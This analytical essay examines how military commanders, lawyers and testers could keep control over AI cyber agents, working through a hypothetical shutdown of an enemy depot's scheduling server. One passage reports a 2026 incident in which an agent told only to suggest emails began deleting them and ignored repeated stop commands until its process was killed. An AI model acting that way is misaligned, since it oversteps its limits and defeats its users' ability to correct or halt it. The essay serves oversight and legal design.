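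Each machine along the route is also in some country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that cyberspace has no stateless manoeuvre space, and that forces may have to move through foreign networks without the knowledge of the state where the equipment is. The *Cyber Commanders' Handbook* (2020), a non-binding guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), says that no nation can claim sovereignty over cyberspace itself, but that states remain sovereign over physical assets, people and territory. An agent that navigates by address may not know which country it has entered. Permission to pass through third-party networks should therefore name the owners and countries it covers, and the agent should stop if it can't identify the owner or the country.

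### When the force must identify the target

NATO members have disagreed in writing about when positive identification must happen. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine placed final positive identification in phase 5, mission planning and force execution. Italy entered a reservation, maintaining that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification in phase 5, specifically in the "fix" step. This implies that Italy would accept earlier identification for a planned target.

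Italy gives no reason in its published reservation. One possible reason is that staff have usually studied a planned target for some time, and an ammunition bunker they identified in phase 2 will still be an ammunition bunker in phase 5. That reasoning applies less well to computers. The scheduling server is a planned target, so on Italy's reading a commander might rely on an identification made before the payroll machine took over its address. NATO's wording is safer here, but the two positions may be closer than they look, since the word "final" suggests that staff will also have identified the target earlier, and Italy's position doesn't forbid a later check.

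The 2021 edition added a definition of positive identification and lists no Italian reservation. NATO warns that the list of reservations may be incomplete, so the omission doesn't prove that Italy changed its position.

The Tallinn handbook covers positive identification and the estimation of collateral effects in separate annexes. This makes sense because even an excellent estimate of the effects of stopping the scheduling server is no use if the agent stops the payroll system instead. NATO CCDCOE launched a second edition in May 2025, so the annex on positive identification may no longer represent its current advice.

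An agent can easily compare the server with the target folder seconds before the shutdown, and again if the connection drops. But if the agent found the server itself, it would be confirming its own work. Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, validation includes checking the accuracy and credibility of the sources used to develop the target. If the agent is the main source, somebody needs to know how often it has been right about similar machines, or to have independent evidence, such as an intercepted message that mentions the server.

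### Entering systems that nobody has validated

In cyber operations, staff often gain access to a computer before choosing it as a target, the reverse of the order the targeting cycle might suggest. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cyber forces gain access through exploitation and can then use that access for several purposes, including nominating targets. NATO CCDCOE similarly says that cyber operations need extensive preparation before mission planning starts. The target folder has to describe software configurations, which staff may be unable to learn without first gaining access.

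An agent could therefore spend weeks in systems that no board has validated without breaking any rule, if someone with the right authority had approved the exploitation. Requiring validation before any entry would often be circular, because the board needs a target folder and the agent often has to enter systems to gather the evidence for it. Approval to enter has to be a separate decision, and the person who makes it will have less evidence than the board will have later.

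Once inside, the agent may already have most of what it needs for an attack. Carter and colleagues pointed out that the same capability can be used for exploitation and attack, and that the effects of the work don't show its purpose. They raised this as a legal problem about which authority applied, but it also affects control, because an agent that enters an unvalidated server to read its configuration might be able to shut it down a moment later.

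The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the access a force needs to collect information may not be enough to create an effect. Designers could therefore give the agent only the tools and privileges it needs for reading until the board has validated the server. The restriction would then not depend entirely on the agent obeying instructions.

### The second server and the hosting firm

As worded, the commander's approval covers only the scheduling server, so the second server would need its own validation. If the board had instead validated the depot's scheduling service as the target, both servers might be "critical elements" of it, NATO's term for parts of a target that are essential to its primary function. The second server would then need only positive identification, which means the agent would have to establish that it runs the scheduling and doesn't, for example, print labels or hold a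 test copy. If the server also turned out to manage deliveries for a civilian clinic, the case would have to go back to the board, which would have validated the service without knowing about that use.

Neither version of the approval covers entry to the hosting firm, which needs a separate permission. The route can also become a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that when a force can't reach a target directly, or prefers not to, it can sometimes create a similar or partial effect through a related one. If the depot depended on its connection to the hosting firm, the agent could cut off the scheduling server by disabling the firm's router. This might well be easier than breaking into the server, and it would satisfy an order that specified only a 12-hour interruption. But the router would then be a target that nobody has validated. Even without the harm to the firm's other customers,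 the router therefore belongs on a list of machines that the agent may pass through but not disrupt.

### Approving a named machine or a class of machines

The cautious rule is that each newly found system needs its own validation, because a board that has considered the scheduling server knows nothing about the owner, users or function of a machine the agent finds later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also make no exemption for targets found during an operation.

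One objection is that such a rule would stop almost any operation after a few moves, because an agent finds new machines each time it surveys the network. If it found 15 on the way to the depot and a board needed two hours for each, validation alone would take 30 hours, more than twice as long as the planned shutdown. The agent might lose access before the board had finished.

The objection is partly mistaken, because most of the 15 machines are not proposed targets. The agent would only look at them or pass through them, which requires permission for access but not validation. The objection is much stronger when the effect itself has to reach many machines. Suppose the depot's scheduling runs on 30 virtual machines that software creates and deletes as demand changes. By the time a board had approved a list of all 30, some of those machines would have been replaced.

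Approval by class avoids this because the board approves a description, such as "virtual machines that run the depot's scheduling program", and the approval covers anything that fits. NATO already uses categories in a limited way. Under its 2016 doctrine, the North Atlantic Council approves categories of time-sensitive targets, and the joint force commander designates specific targets within them. A commander still decides whether a particular missile launcher, for example, belongs to an approved category.

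In ordinary combat, soldiers who meet an enemy tank act on rules of engagement that describe what they may attack, without waiting for a board to validate the target. NATO calls this combat engagement and keeps it separate from targeting, for cases too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. It is a weak precedent for an agent that meets an enemy server, because the server usually poses no immediate danger and the agent can't recognise it as soldiers recognise a tank. The agent has to infer what the server is from names, software and traffic.

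The main risk of approval by class is that the agent decides what belongs to the class. The board has already judged a named target worth affecting, so the agent only has to find it. With a class, the agent's decision that a machine fits the description serves as both validation and identification. A vague description makes this risk much worse. If the class were "systems that support air-defence logistics", the agent could reasonably include the hosting firm's router, since the depot's traffic passes through it. The agent could then do harm without leaving its assigned scope, because the scope would be too wide.

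A better description would be a set of tests that separate software can run without relying on the agent's opinion. A machine might qualify only if it was inside the depot's network, ran a specified version of the scheduling program and had no accounts belonging to outsiders. Each test would exclude some mistakes, but a machine running a training copy of the program might pass all of them.

Where the machines last long enough, a person can confirm membership in batches. The agent lists every machine that passes the tests, and an officer reviews the list once before the shutdown, using independent intelligence to check any doubtful entries. That would replace 30 validations with one description and one review. For virtual machines that disappear within minutes, this wouldn't work, and the board would have to validate the scheduling service as a whole and accept that software will pick out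 the individual machines. The board should do so only if confident that nothing else runs on those machines.

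## Legal review of the tool and of the operation

Before the target board validates the depot's scheduling server, a lawyer advises the board on whether the attack would be lawful. Other lawyers should already have examined the agent itself, probably months earlier and without knowing about the depot. People call both jobs "legal review", so a commander who hears that the agent has passed legal review may think the planned shutdown is lawful, which the earlier review can't establish.

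### Two kinds of review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but runs similar reviews. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, date the American practice to 1974 and trace the current requirement to Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's policy on acquisition. They distinguish this legal review from the senior policy review of autonomous weapons and from testing, which establishes what a weapon can do.

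Legal reviewers mainly assess whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. A rifle passes easily, even though a soldier could murder someone with it. For software, the hardest question is usually whether its users can direct it at a military target. A program that spread to and wiped every machine it could reach would probably fail review, because nobody could confine it to the enemy's machines.

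Legal advice on an operation covers one use of a weapon. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. In the depot example, the adviser would consider the specific server, route and hospital, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. US law also separates the weapon from its use. The Pentagon must send Congress the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter and report the use of such a weapon within 48 hours.

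### What reviewers can certify about an agent

Suppose lawyers approve the agent in March, with a particular language model and 12 tools. In May, the agent finds that none of the 12 works on the depot's server, so it writes a thirteenth, which the March review could not have covered.

It is unclear whether the thirteenth tool needs its own legal review. The 2006 guide to weapons reviews by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for review of existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function. A 2011 US Air Force instruction, since replaced, required legal review of software intended to disrupt or damage an adversary's systems, but not of software intended solely to give access for collecting data. Under that rule, a tool that stops the server would need a review, while one that only gets the agent inside would not. However, an agent can write either kind, and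 a badly written access tool could crash the hosting firm's machines.

Reviewers could instead certify limits on what the agent may do. For example, the agent might be free to write its own access tools but have to choose any tool that causes an effect from a reviewed set. That would not be enough, because an agent with an administrator's privileges might be able to stop a server using the server's own controls. The limits need to cover the agent's privileges and the effects it may cause, as well as its tools. Before the final step, the agent could also wait for a lawyer and an engineer to examine anything new.

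Replacing the underlying model causes a different problem, because the agent may behave differently even though its name, tools and orders stay the same. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reasons to retrain models on recent data from the theatre, and that even small changes to the data or the training can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than developing the next. A review that starts only when a system is ready for use will therefore be late, and any defect it finds may require expensive changes to every version built since.

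One proposal is to embed legal and operational advisers in defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. This would probably help with planned upgrades, although the firms would decide when to consult the advisers and might not do so when in a hurry. It would not cover tools that the agent writes long after the firm has delivered it. At the least, a review should specify which version of the model it covers and lapse when that version is replaced.

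### Whether the law requires a person's decision

Some lawyers argue that the law of war already requires a human decision on every attack. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attack must stop. They reason that only people can have these duties, since software can't be legally responsible.

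The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts that the duties fall on people and not on weapons, but concludes only that people must use a weapon lawfully. The weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements itself. On this view, a commander who verifies the scheduling server, checks how reliably the agent recognises such machines and then launches the agent has planned and decided on the attack. Article 57 doesn't specify when the decision must be made or forbid using software for verification.

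The duty is still demanding, because states commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. If the agent can safely wait ten minutes at the server while an officer checks the server against independent intelligence, and such checks often catch mistakes, a commander who skips the check has probably not done everything feasible. The case for a pause is much weaker if waiting would probably lose the only access, or if the officer would see only the agent's own report. The same rule could therefore require a final approval point in one operation but not in another.

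The duty to cancel is harder to apply, because the treaty doesn't specify who must notice the mistake. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical ability to cancel. If the agent reaches the payroll machine by mistake and no person is watching, the error may not be apparent to anyone with that authority. But a force that set up the operation so that nobody could notice the error would have trouble showing that it took all feasible precautions beforehand. The agent's supervisors therefore need a way to stop it.

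An instruction to stop may not be enough to halt an agent. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a civilian incident from February 2026 in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion without taking any action. The agent lost that restriction when it condensed its working memory. It began deleting emails and kept going despite repeated commands to stop, until the user physically ended the process. A commander who can cancel an operation only by messaging the agent could have the same problem. A control that cuts the agent off from its tools would be safer.

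### One attack or many

If a person must decide on each attack, the number of decisions depends on what counts as one attack. An artillery battery that fires 60 shells at an ammunition dump is normally making a single attack, and nobody expects a separate decision for each shell. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. A commander who has verified both the scheduling server and its backup could reasonably treat shutting them down as one attack.

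Treating three months of action against the enemy's air-defence supplies as one attack would be much less reasonable. The commander would decide only once, at the start, before anyone knew what most of the targets were, and would have almost nothing to verify.

Additional Protocol I limits this sort of bundling in bombardment. An attacker may not treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The rule applies to networks only by analogy, but the analogy seems good. If the second server turned out to be rented by the depot from the hosting firm, the two servers would be separate military objectives, one of them surrounded by dozens of civilian systems. The attacker would need a separate decision for each.

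A single decision may still cover many steps against one target. Saito and colleagues provide a useful way of describing such decisions, with a five-level scale of how much a person fixes when launching an agent. Applied to the depot, it looks like this:

| Level | What the person fixes | Example of an order | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Run this tool on this server at 02:00, in this sequence | Nothing of substance |
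| 2 | Target and type of method | Stop the scheduling program on this server | The particular technique |
| 3 | Target | Disable this server for 12 hours | The method |
| 4 | A class or area of targets | Stop scheduling at this depot | The machines and the method |
| 5 | An objective | Disrupt the enemy's air-defence supplies | The depots, machines and methods |

Saito and colleagues devised the scale for a different legal question, namely when a civilian who launches a cyber agent takes a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection from attack. They find that the existing legal test works at levels 1 and 2, becomes contested at levels 3 and 4, and fails at level 5. A person who lays a mine or releases an ordinary computer worm has already built the important choices into it. At level 5, the agent makes those choices after launch, using information the person never had.

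The scale applies fairly well to commanders too, because they can verify a target only once someone has identified it. At level 3, the commander can have the server checked before launch, and one decision can then satisfy Article 57 for the whole route. At level 4, the commander approves a class of targets, and much depends on how precisely that class is described. At level 5, the commander can't verify the targets at launch, so the order needs further human decisions as the agent finds them. The legal argument therefore supports a human decision on every identified target, but not on every step.

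Saito and colleagues treat approvals during the operation separately from the scale, and warn that these approvals offer less protection as systems get better at framing the options they present. They also recommend that companies hosting agents record each launch's level on the scale. An armed force that did this would have evidence of how much its commander had actually decided.

### Which cyber operations count as attacks

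All of this depends on the operation being an attack, which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Since malicious code isn't violent in the ordinary sense, lawyers mostly look at its consequences. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Opening a dam's gates by computer and flooding a village would clearly qualify.

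The depot's server is a harder case because it stops working for 12 hours without physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts would treat loss of function as damage if repair required new physical parts, and some would include cases where the owner had to reinstall the operating system. The ICRC goes further and regards an operation during an armed conflict as an attack if it aims to disable a computer or network. In its 2019 position, France includes temporary loss of service if the adversary has to act to restore it. Israel required physical damage in a 2020 statement.

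The legal status of the same order differs across these positions. If the server restarts by itself after 12 hours, the shutdown is an attack under the ICRC's position but not under France's or Israel's. If the depot's staff have to reinstall the software, it is an attack under France's position as well. An agent that is free to choose its method could therefore change the legal status of the operation after the commander has approved it. A cautious commander would treat any deliberate shutdown as an attack, which avoids the problem but requires some extra checking.

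States and lawyers also disagree about how far the law protects data. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not legally an "object" because it is intangible. On this view, deleting data is an attack only if the deletion also disables a system or harms someone. France extends protection to civilian content such as bank and medical data. The ICRC has argued that civilians should not lose protection merely because an office keeps its files on a computer instead of on paper. In the hosting firm example, the hospital's records are the easier case because the law separately requires armed forces to respect and protect medical services at all times. Protection is much less certain for a furniture shop's sales records on the same machine.

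Espionage and access mostly fall outside the definition of an attack. The law of war doesn't forbid spying, and reading files or passing through a machine normally injures nobody and damages nothing. In the depot case, only the shutdown is likely to be an attack, and on the narrowest view even the shutdown isn't one. Article 57 therefore can't justify an approval point before the agent enters the hosting firm, unless someone expects the entry itself to cause serious harm.

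Some duties still apply to the earlier steps. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in "military operations", a broader term than attacks, although lawyers disagree about how much cyber activity the term covers. The *Law of War Manual* says that a cyber operation short of an attack must not target civilians or civilian objects without military necessity. Commanders have other reasons to control entry, such as the risk of losing intelligence and the rights of the country where the machines are.

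### Operations outside armed conflict

Most cyber operations by states take place outside armed conflict, where the law of war's tests for targets and proportionality do not directly apply. A military supply server may be a lawful target in a war, but its military use gives other states no right to shut it down in peacetime.

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Many governments judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. By that test, a 12-hour scheduling outage would probably not qualify. It might still be unlawful intervention if one state used it to coerce another over a matter the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy.

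Governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. France considers that unauthorised entry into its systems may by itself violate its sovereignty. The United Kingdom doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such operations. Lawyers advising the two governments might therefore disagree about whether the agent's passage through the hosting firm breaches international law.

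A state that has suffered an unlawful act may sometimes respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop. These must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They don't excuse a violation of a third country's rights, so they wouldn't settle whether an operation may affect a hosting firm in a neutral state. A government has to decide whether to rely on countermeasures, since someone must conclude that another state broke the law and that this response is justified. An agent may help collect the evidence, but the approval has to come from a higher level than it might in a war.

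The Pentagon requires its forces to act consistently with the fundamental principles of the law of war in all military operations, including those outside armed conflict. Its lawyers would therefore probably consider proportionality and the distinction between military and civilian objects before a peacetime shutdown, even if the detailed treaty rules didn't apply.

### The directive that excludes cyberspace

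Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover cyberspace capabilities, so several useful requirements do not apply to the depot agent. The directive requires covered weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot, but the weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more input from an operator.

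Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must repeat this review if a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions or targets. A similar rule would suit an agent whose developers replace its model, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a substantial difference.

On 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains no instruction to keep or remove the cyberspace exclusion. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and Wood and Hamilton still treated revision as a proposal in late September. No updated edition appears to be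 public as of early December 2026, so the exclusion remains in the latest public version, from January 2023, but the Pentagon may be planning to change it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which might contain relevant rules.

People outside the Pentagon want different things from the update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. It focuses mainly on software that directs drones and doesn't discuss the cyberspace exclusion. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgement.

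The broader definition CSIS proposes wouldn't by itself bring the depot agent under the directive, because the exclusion is a separate clause. Even if that clause were removed, the agent might not need a senior review, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. That exemption might well cover an agent that switches off a server.

NSPM-11 has no general exclusion for cyberspace. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That resembles a human on the loop more than a human in the loop. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should cover a supplier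 replacing the agent's model. However, that approval need not include a new legal review.

### Testing under Instruction 3600.03

The Pentagon's rules for testing cyber tools cover AI. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (Instruction 3600.03, 2026) took effect on 15 July 2026 and replaced an instruction from 2022. It covers attack tools, exploitation tools, and any code whose decision logic causes an attack effect. It doesn't apply to the National Security Agency's tools for signals intelligence.

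Testers work from a list of more than 20 considerations, including reliability, misuse, whether an enemy could detect the tool, and whether someone else could take it over. They also assess both access tools and attack tools for possible harm to systems other than the target. This scope is broader than that of the Air Force's old rule for legal reviews, which left out software built solely for access and data collection. The detailed standards are in a guidebook on a website for authorised users, so outsiders can't tell how well an agent has to perform.

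Two exclusions matter for agents. One covers unmodified software that is already publicly available, which might include the underlying model, though not the agent's own attack logic. The other covers techniques that use a target's existing functions. If the agent stopped the server using the server's ordinary controls, the agent would still need testing, but the technique might not.

The Department of War does not automatically require retesting for a new model. Developers must report updates and changes in the target environment to the responsible office in their service or agency, and should recommend whether to retest. The office then decides. This system is poorly suited to tools that the agent writes during a mission, because testing should come before use and the instruction defines a developer as "an individual".

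In an emergency, a combatant commander using their own authority may waive "one or more, but not all" of the test considerations. Read literally, this would let them waive every consideration except one. For operations under US Cyber Command's authority, they need its commander's agreement. They may request a waiver of unlimited length, but Cyber Command's commander decides how long it lasts. The instruction forbids using waivers to bypass the whole framework, and the responsible office must still complete the skipped tests. For a single operation against the depot, though, the results might arrive after the agent had shut down the server.

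Combatant commanders can also approve changes to testing to suit the pace of operations, so they may be able to shorten testing without a formal waiver.

The instruction doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions. "Command and control" is on the test list for every type of tool, so testers might check whether an operator can stop the agent, but the public text doesn't require them to. Legal review isn't part of the tests. It appears only in the template for requesting a waiver, which has a space for the combatant command's own assessment.

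### Lawyers in a large war

Even a good system of legal review needs enough lawyers. Charles Pede, then the US Army's most senior lawyer, and Peter Hayden argued in *The Eighteenth Gap* (2021) that a large war would leave little room for the close legal scrutiny common in Iraq and Afghanistan, because commanders would have many more targets, less time and less reliable communications. They also worried that soldiers and the public mistook the policy restrictions of those wars for legal requirements. They wanted commanders in a large war to keep all the freedom the law allows.

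Their argument is persuasive about lawyers. The law of war doesn't require a lawyer's consent to each attack, so a busy headquarters can lawfully act without it. But the commander must still take feasible precautions, however few lawyers there are.

A force that uses agents could have its lawyers do more of their work before an operation. They could help write the limits on the agent's actions and the conditions under which it must stop, then spend their time during the operation on cases those rules don't settle. Many cyber operations also take weeks to prepare, which gives lawyers more time than they would have with an artillery target. But this advantage could disappear if agents made operations much easier to start, because a legal office that can properly examine three planned operations in a week can't do the same for a hundred. Lawyers who wrote the rules for an operation against a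 depot may also not have known that a hospital was on the agent's route to it.

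## Estimating collateral effects in connected networks

Before anyone can weigh the risk to the hospital, someone has to find out that it uses the hosting firm and work out what might happen to the hospital as a result. For bombs and missiles, US forces have a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation, which draws on weapons tests. The equivalent for cyber operations, the collateral effects estimate, has much less evidence to draw on.

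### The method for conventional weapons

The latest public edition of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Before a force engages any target, it has to answer five questions:

1. Has the force positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
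3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Identification comes first for a practical reason. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

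Protected places fall into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps, and dams whose failure would flood civilian areas. Category II includes homes, markets, banks, food stores and most power stations. The categories cover only buildings and other facilities, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had no sensitivity criteria for anything else. So the hospital in the depot case is in Category I, but its patient records, stored on a rented machine across town, have no category. The hosting firm might still qualify for the no-strike list, because a computer network can be listed if it supports a protected function such as running a hospital. But staff might have to add networks to the list by hand, and they could easily miss a firm whose customers nobody had checked.

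The analysis has up to five levels. At each of the first four, analysts draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a reference table, and look for protected objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can normally stop. Otherwise they go up a level and consider a more restricted attack, usually with a smaller radius.

| Level | What analysts examine | What a "low" result allows |
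|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest hazard area, any civilian use of the target, and dangers such as toxic clouds or floods | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The hazard area for guided weapons in general | Most guided weapons of the type examined |
| 3 | A particular warhead, delivery method and fuze | That combination, or in some cases a smaller warhead |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, assuming that civilians are indoors | A particular warhead, normally set to explode inside the target or underground |
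| 5 | Expected civilian casualties | The attack under stated restrictions, such as "night attack only" |

The restrictions protect civilians but make the attack harder to carry out, so each level adds some risk to the mission. Some targets, including any that serve both military and civilian purposes, need a Level 5 analysis whatever the radius.

The Level 5 casualty estimate is simple arithmetic. For example, the hazard area from bombing the depot might cover 2,500 square feet of a clinic next door. If the clinic has four people per 1,000 square feet by day, about ten people are in the affected part. Analysts multiply that number by 0.25 for people indoors in the outer half of the hazard area, which gives 2.5 casualties, and round up to three. At night, with one person per 1,000 square feet, the estimate falls to one.

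Under the 2015 edition, analysts then compared the estimate with a casualty limit in the rules of engagement. If the limit was two, they would rate the attack on the depot "low" but allow it only at night. If the estimate exceeded the limit at every available time, they would rate it "high" and normally refer it to a higher authority as a sensitive target.

The Pentagon removed that limit from the method in 2018 because, a spokesman told Defense Daily, it was neither effective nor useful. The edition that made the change is classified, so outsiders can't see which results now require a decision from a higher authority.

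A higher commander may not add much scrutiny. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily about waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for authority to exceed the limit. Gersten said Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". A referral that always produces the same answer is a weak check, though this is only one officer's recollection and perhaps every request was sound.

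### What the estimate rests on

The radius, the most important number in the method, comes from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models of the physics. The technical group that publishes the tables rounds it up to be cautious. At the first three levels, the radius corresponds to a less than 10% chance of a serious wound for someone standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. Analysts apply it to images normally no more than 90 days old. They may be wrong about who is inside a building, but they know roughly what the bomb will do and that its effects weaken with distance.

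Even for bombs, the method has gaps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that weapons work as designed. They leave out both passers-by whose presence analysts can't predict and secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off stored ammunition. On 17 March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in West Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died, according to the Pentagon account that Defense Daily cites. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there. The bomb's own radius was a poor guide to the harm because so much of it came from the planted explosives.

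### Dependence between systems

Harm in a network usually spreads when one effect triggers another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that a thousand miles of physical distance may matter less than the number of links to the next system or how similar its code is. The 2015 method for estimating collateral effects excludes cyber operations. The Joint Chiefs had no joint method for estimating these effects, so they advised the combatant commands to develop one with US Cyber Command, using the same five questions.

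Collateral estimates for connected networks use dependence, meaning which systems need which others to work, in place of distance. If a furniture shop's website runs on the same physical machine as a hospital's records, an operation against one could affect the other even if the shop and hospital are in different cities. An operation against a clinic may not affect another clinic on the same street if the two use different suppliers.

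In their cyberspace doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe cascading effects, which travel from the targeted system to related ones, sometimes through links that planners didn't know about. They can move down to subordinate systems, sideways to similar ones or up to higher-level ones. For example, the agent's entry might overload the hosting firm's shared storage. The virtual machines that need it would freeze, along with the hospital's records, and doctors could no longer check which drugs a patient was taking.

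Compounding effects occur when several effects interact. If the firm's engineers restarted every machine at once, they might overload the storage again and keep the hospital offline for much longer than the first fault alone would have. An analyst who considered the overload and the restart separately would underestimate the outage.

Planners can reduce these risks by changing a tool's code or timing, much as they would change the fuze on a bomb. The agent could wait until the storage was least busy, or use a tool that worked only on the depot's network.

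The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want planners to consider how much control the force has over an effect's duration. An effect that the force can recall, undo or end is operator-reversible and may carry a lower risk of discovery or retaliation. Other effects may need more coordination beforehand. The scheduling server's shutdown is operator-reversible only while the agent keeps its access. If the depot's administrators disconnect the server after an hour, the force can no longer restart it, even though the commander approved the operation as reversible.

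Restoring a machine doesn't undo everything that happened while it was down. A hospital's records might come back intact after six hours, but a patient who received the wrong drug in the meantime could still be ill. An approver who sees "reversible" on a request should ask who can reverse the effect, how quickly, and what would remain afterwards.

### NotPetya and Viasat

Two attacks that the United States and its allies attribute to Russia are good tests of what an estimate would need to include. The first, NotPetya, entered networks in June 2017 through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. Multinational companies with offices in Ukraine also used the program, and the malware spread by itself through their internal networks. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their data back. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and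 45,000 PCs. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

One victim was a hospital group in Pennsylvania, which lost access to patient records. In a later lawsuit, the group said the code had reached it through a connection to a supplier of medical dictation software. To predict this, an analyst would have had to follow the links from a Ukrainian tax program to an American software company and on to its customers, and almost none of those links would have appeared on a map of Ukraine's networks.

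NotPetya suggests that the harm from self-spreading code is close to impossible to estimate, because the analyst has to consider every network the code might reach. It doesn't prove that careful estimates fail, since the attackers may never have tried to limit the harm.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the management system of Viasat's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's armed forces used. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating electricity. Confining a tool to the intended service is therefore not enough to prevent collateral effects if civilians also use that service.

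Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped tens of thousands of replacements because this was quicker. The attackers probably couldn't have repaired the modems remotely, since a disabled modem could no longer connect to the network. The effect was not operator-reversible by the US definition, even though a technician with the modem in hand could reverse it.

Using Viasat as a case study, the CyberPeace Institute (2023) warns that measurements of harm have concentrated on the direct impact on targeted systems and organisations. Such an estimate would include the modems but could easily miss the wind turbines that relied on them for remote monitoring.

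### Five per cent of forty customers

In the depot case, all 40 of the hosting firm's customers might share one physical machine. Suppose analysts estimate a 5% chance that the operation's effects will spread to that machine and stop it. The expected loss is 5% of 40, or two customers. An approver who sees "expected loss: 2" may picture two small businesses going offline for an afternoon and accept the risk.

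When an operation has a 5% chance of stopping a machine that serves 40 customers, including a hospital, either none of them loses service or all 40 do. The average loss is two customers, an outcome that can't happen. That average would describe the risk much better if each customer had a separate machine with its own independent 5% chance of failing.

| | One shared machine | 40 separate machines |
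|---|---|---|
| Average number of customers lost | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that nobody loses service | 95% | 13% |
| Chance that more than six lose service | 5% | About 0.3% |
| Chance that all 40 lose service | 5% | Practically zero |
| Chance that the hospital loses service | 5% | 5% |

Separate machines make some harm likely but a disaster unlikely, whereas a shared machine will probably lead to no harm, but any harm will be severe. A commander could reasonably prefer either risk. If the local pharmacy and ambulance service also rented from the firm, losing all the customers at once would be far worse than losing a few at random, because the hospital could not turn to the others for help.

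The average also gives the hospital the same weight as the furniture shop, as one customer out of 40. The hospital's importance depends partly on its backup. If it keeps a second copy of its records elsewhere, and that copy has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance of losing both is 0.5%. If both copies are on the same machine, the chance is 5%. Finding out where the backup is stored would probably improve the estimate more than any further calculation.

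The 5% figure in the depot case is not directly comparable with the chance of serious injury, up to 10%, that the first three levels of the conventional method accept. The 10% applies to one person at the edge of the hazard area, and the risk falls for people further away. In the depot case, all 40 customers are equally exposed to a single event.

The 5% estimate is also much less certain than a tested radius. If the analysts put the true figure between 1% and 20%, the average loss would range from 0.4 to eight customers. The request would be more useful if they gave the approver that range, explained that all 40 customers would lose service together, estimated how long the outage would last, and disclosed that nobody had checked the hospital's backup.

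Averages are more useful to someone responsible for many operations. If a force ran 20 similar operations against different depots, each with an independent 5% chance of stopping a shared machine, the chance of stopping at least one would be about 64%. Twenty officers who each approved one operation might all think a stoppage in their own operation unlikely, so somebody above them needs to see the combined risk.

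### The estimate and the legal judgement

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the collateral effects estimate as a tool that helps the commander understand risk. Even a good estimate doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful. A policy may permit only operations that will probably cause little or no collateral effect, but an operation that meets this standard must also pass a separate proportionality analysis where the law of war requires one.

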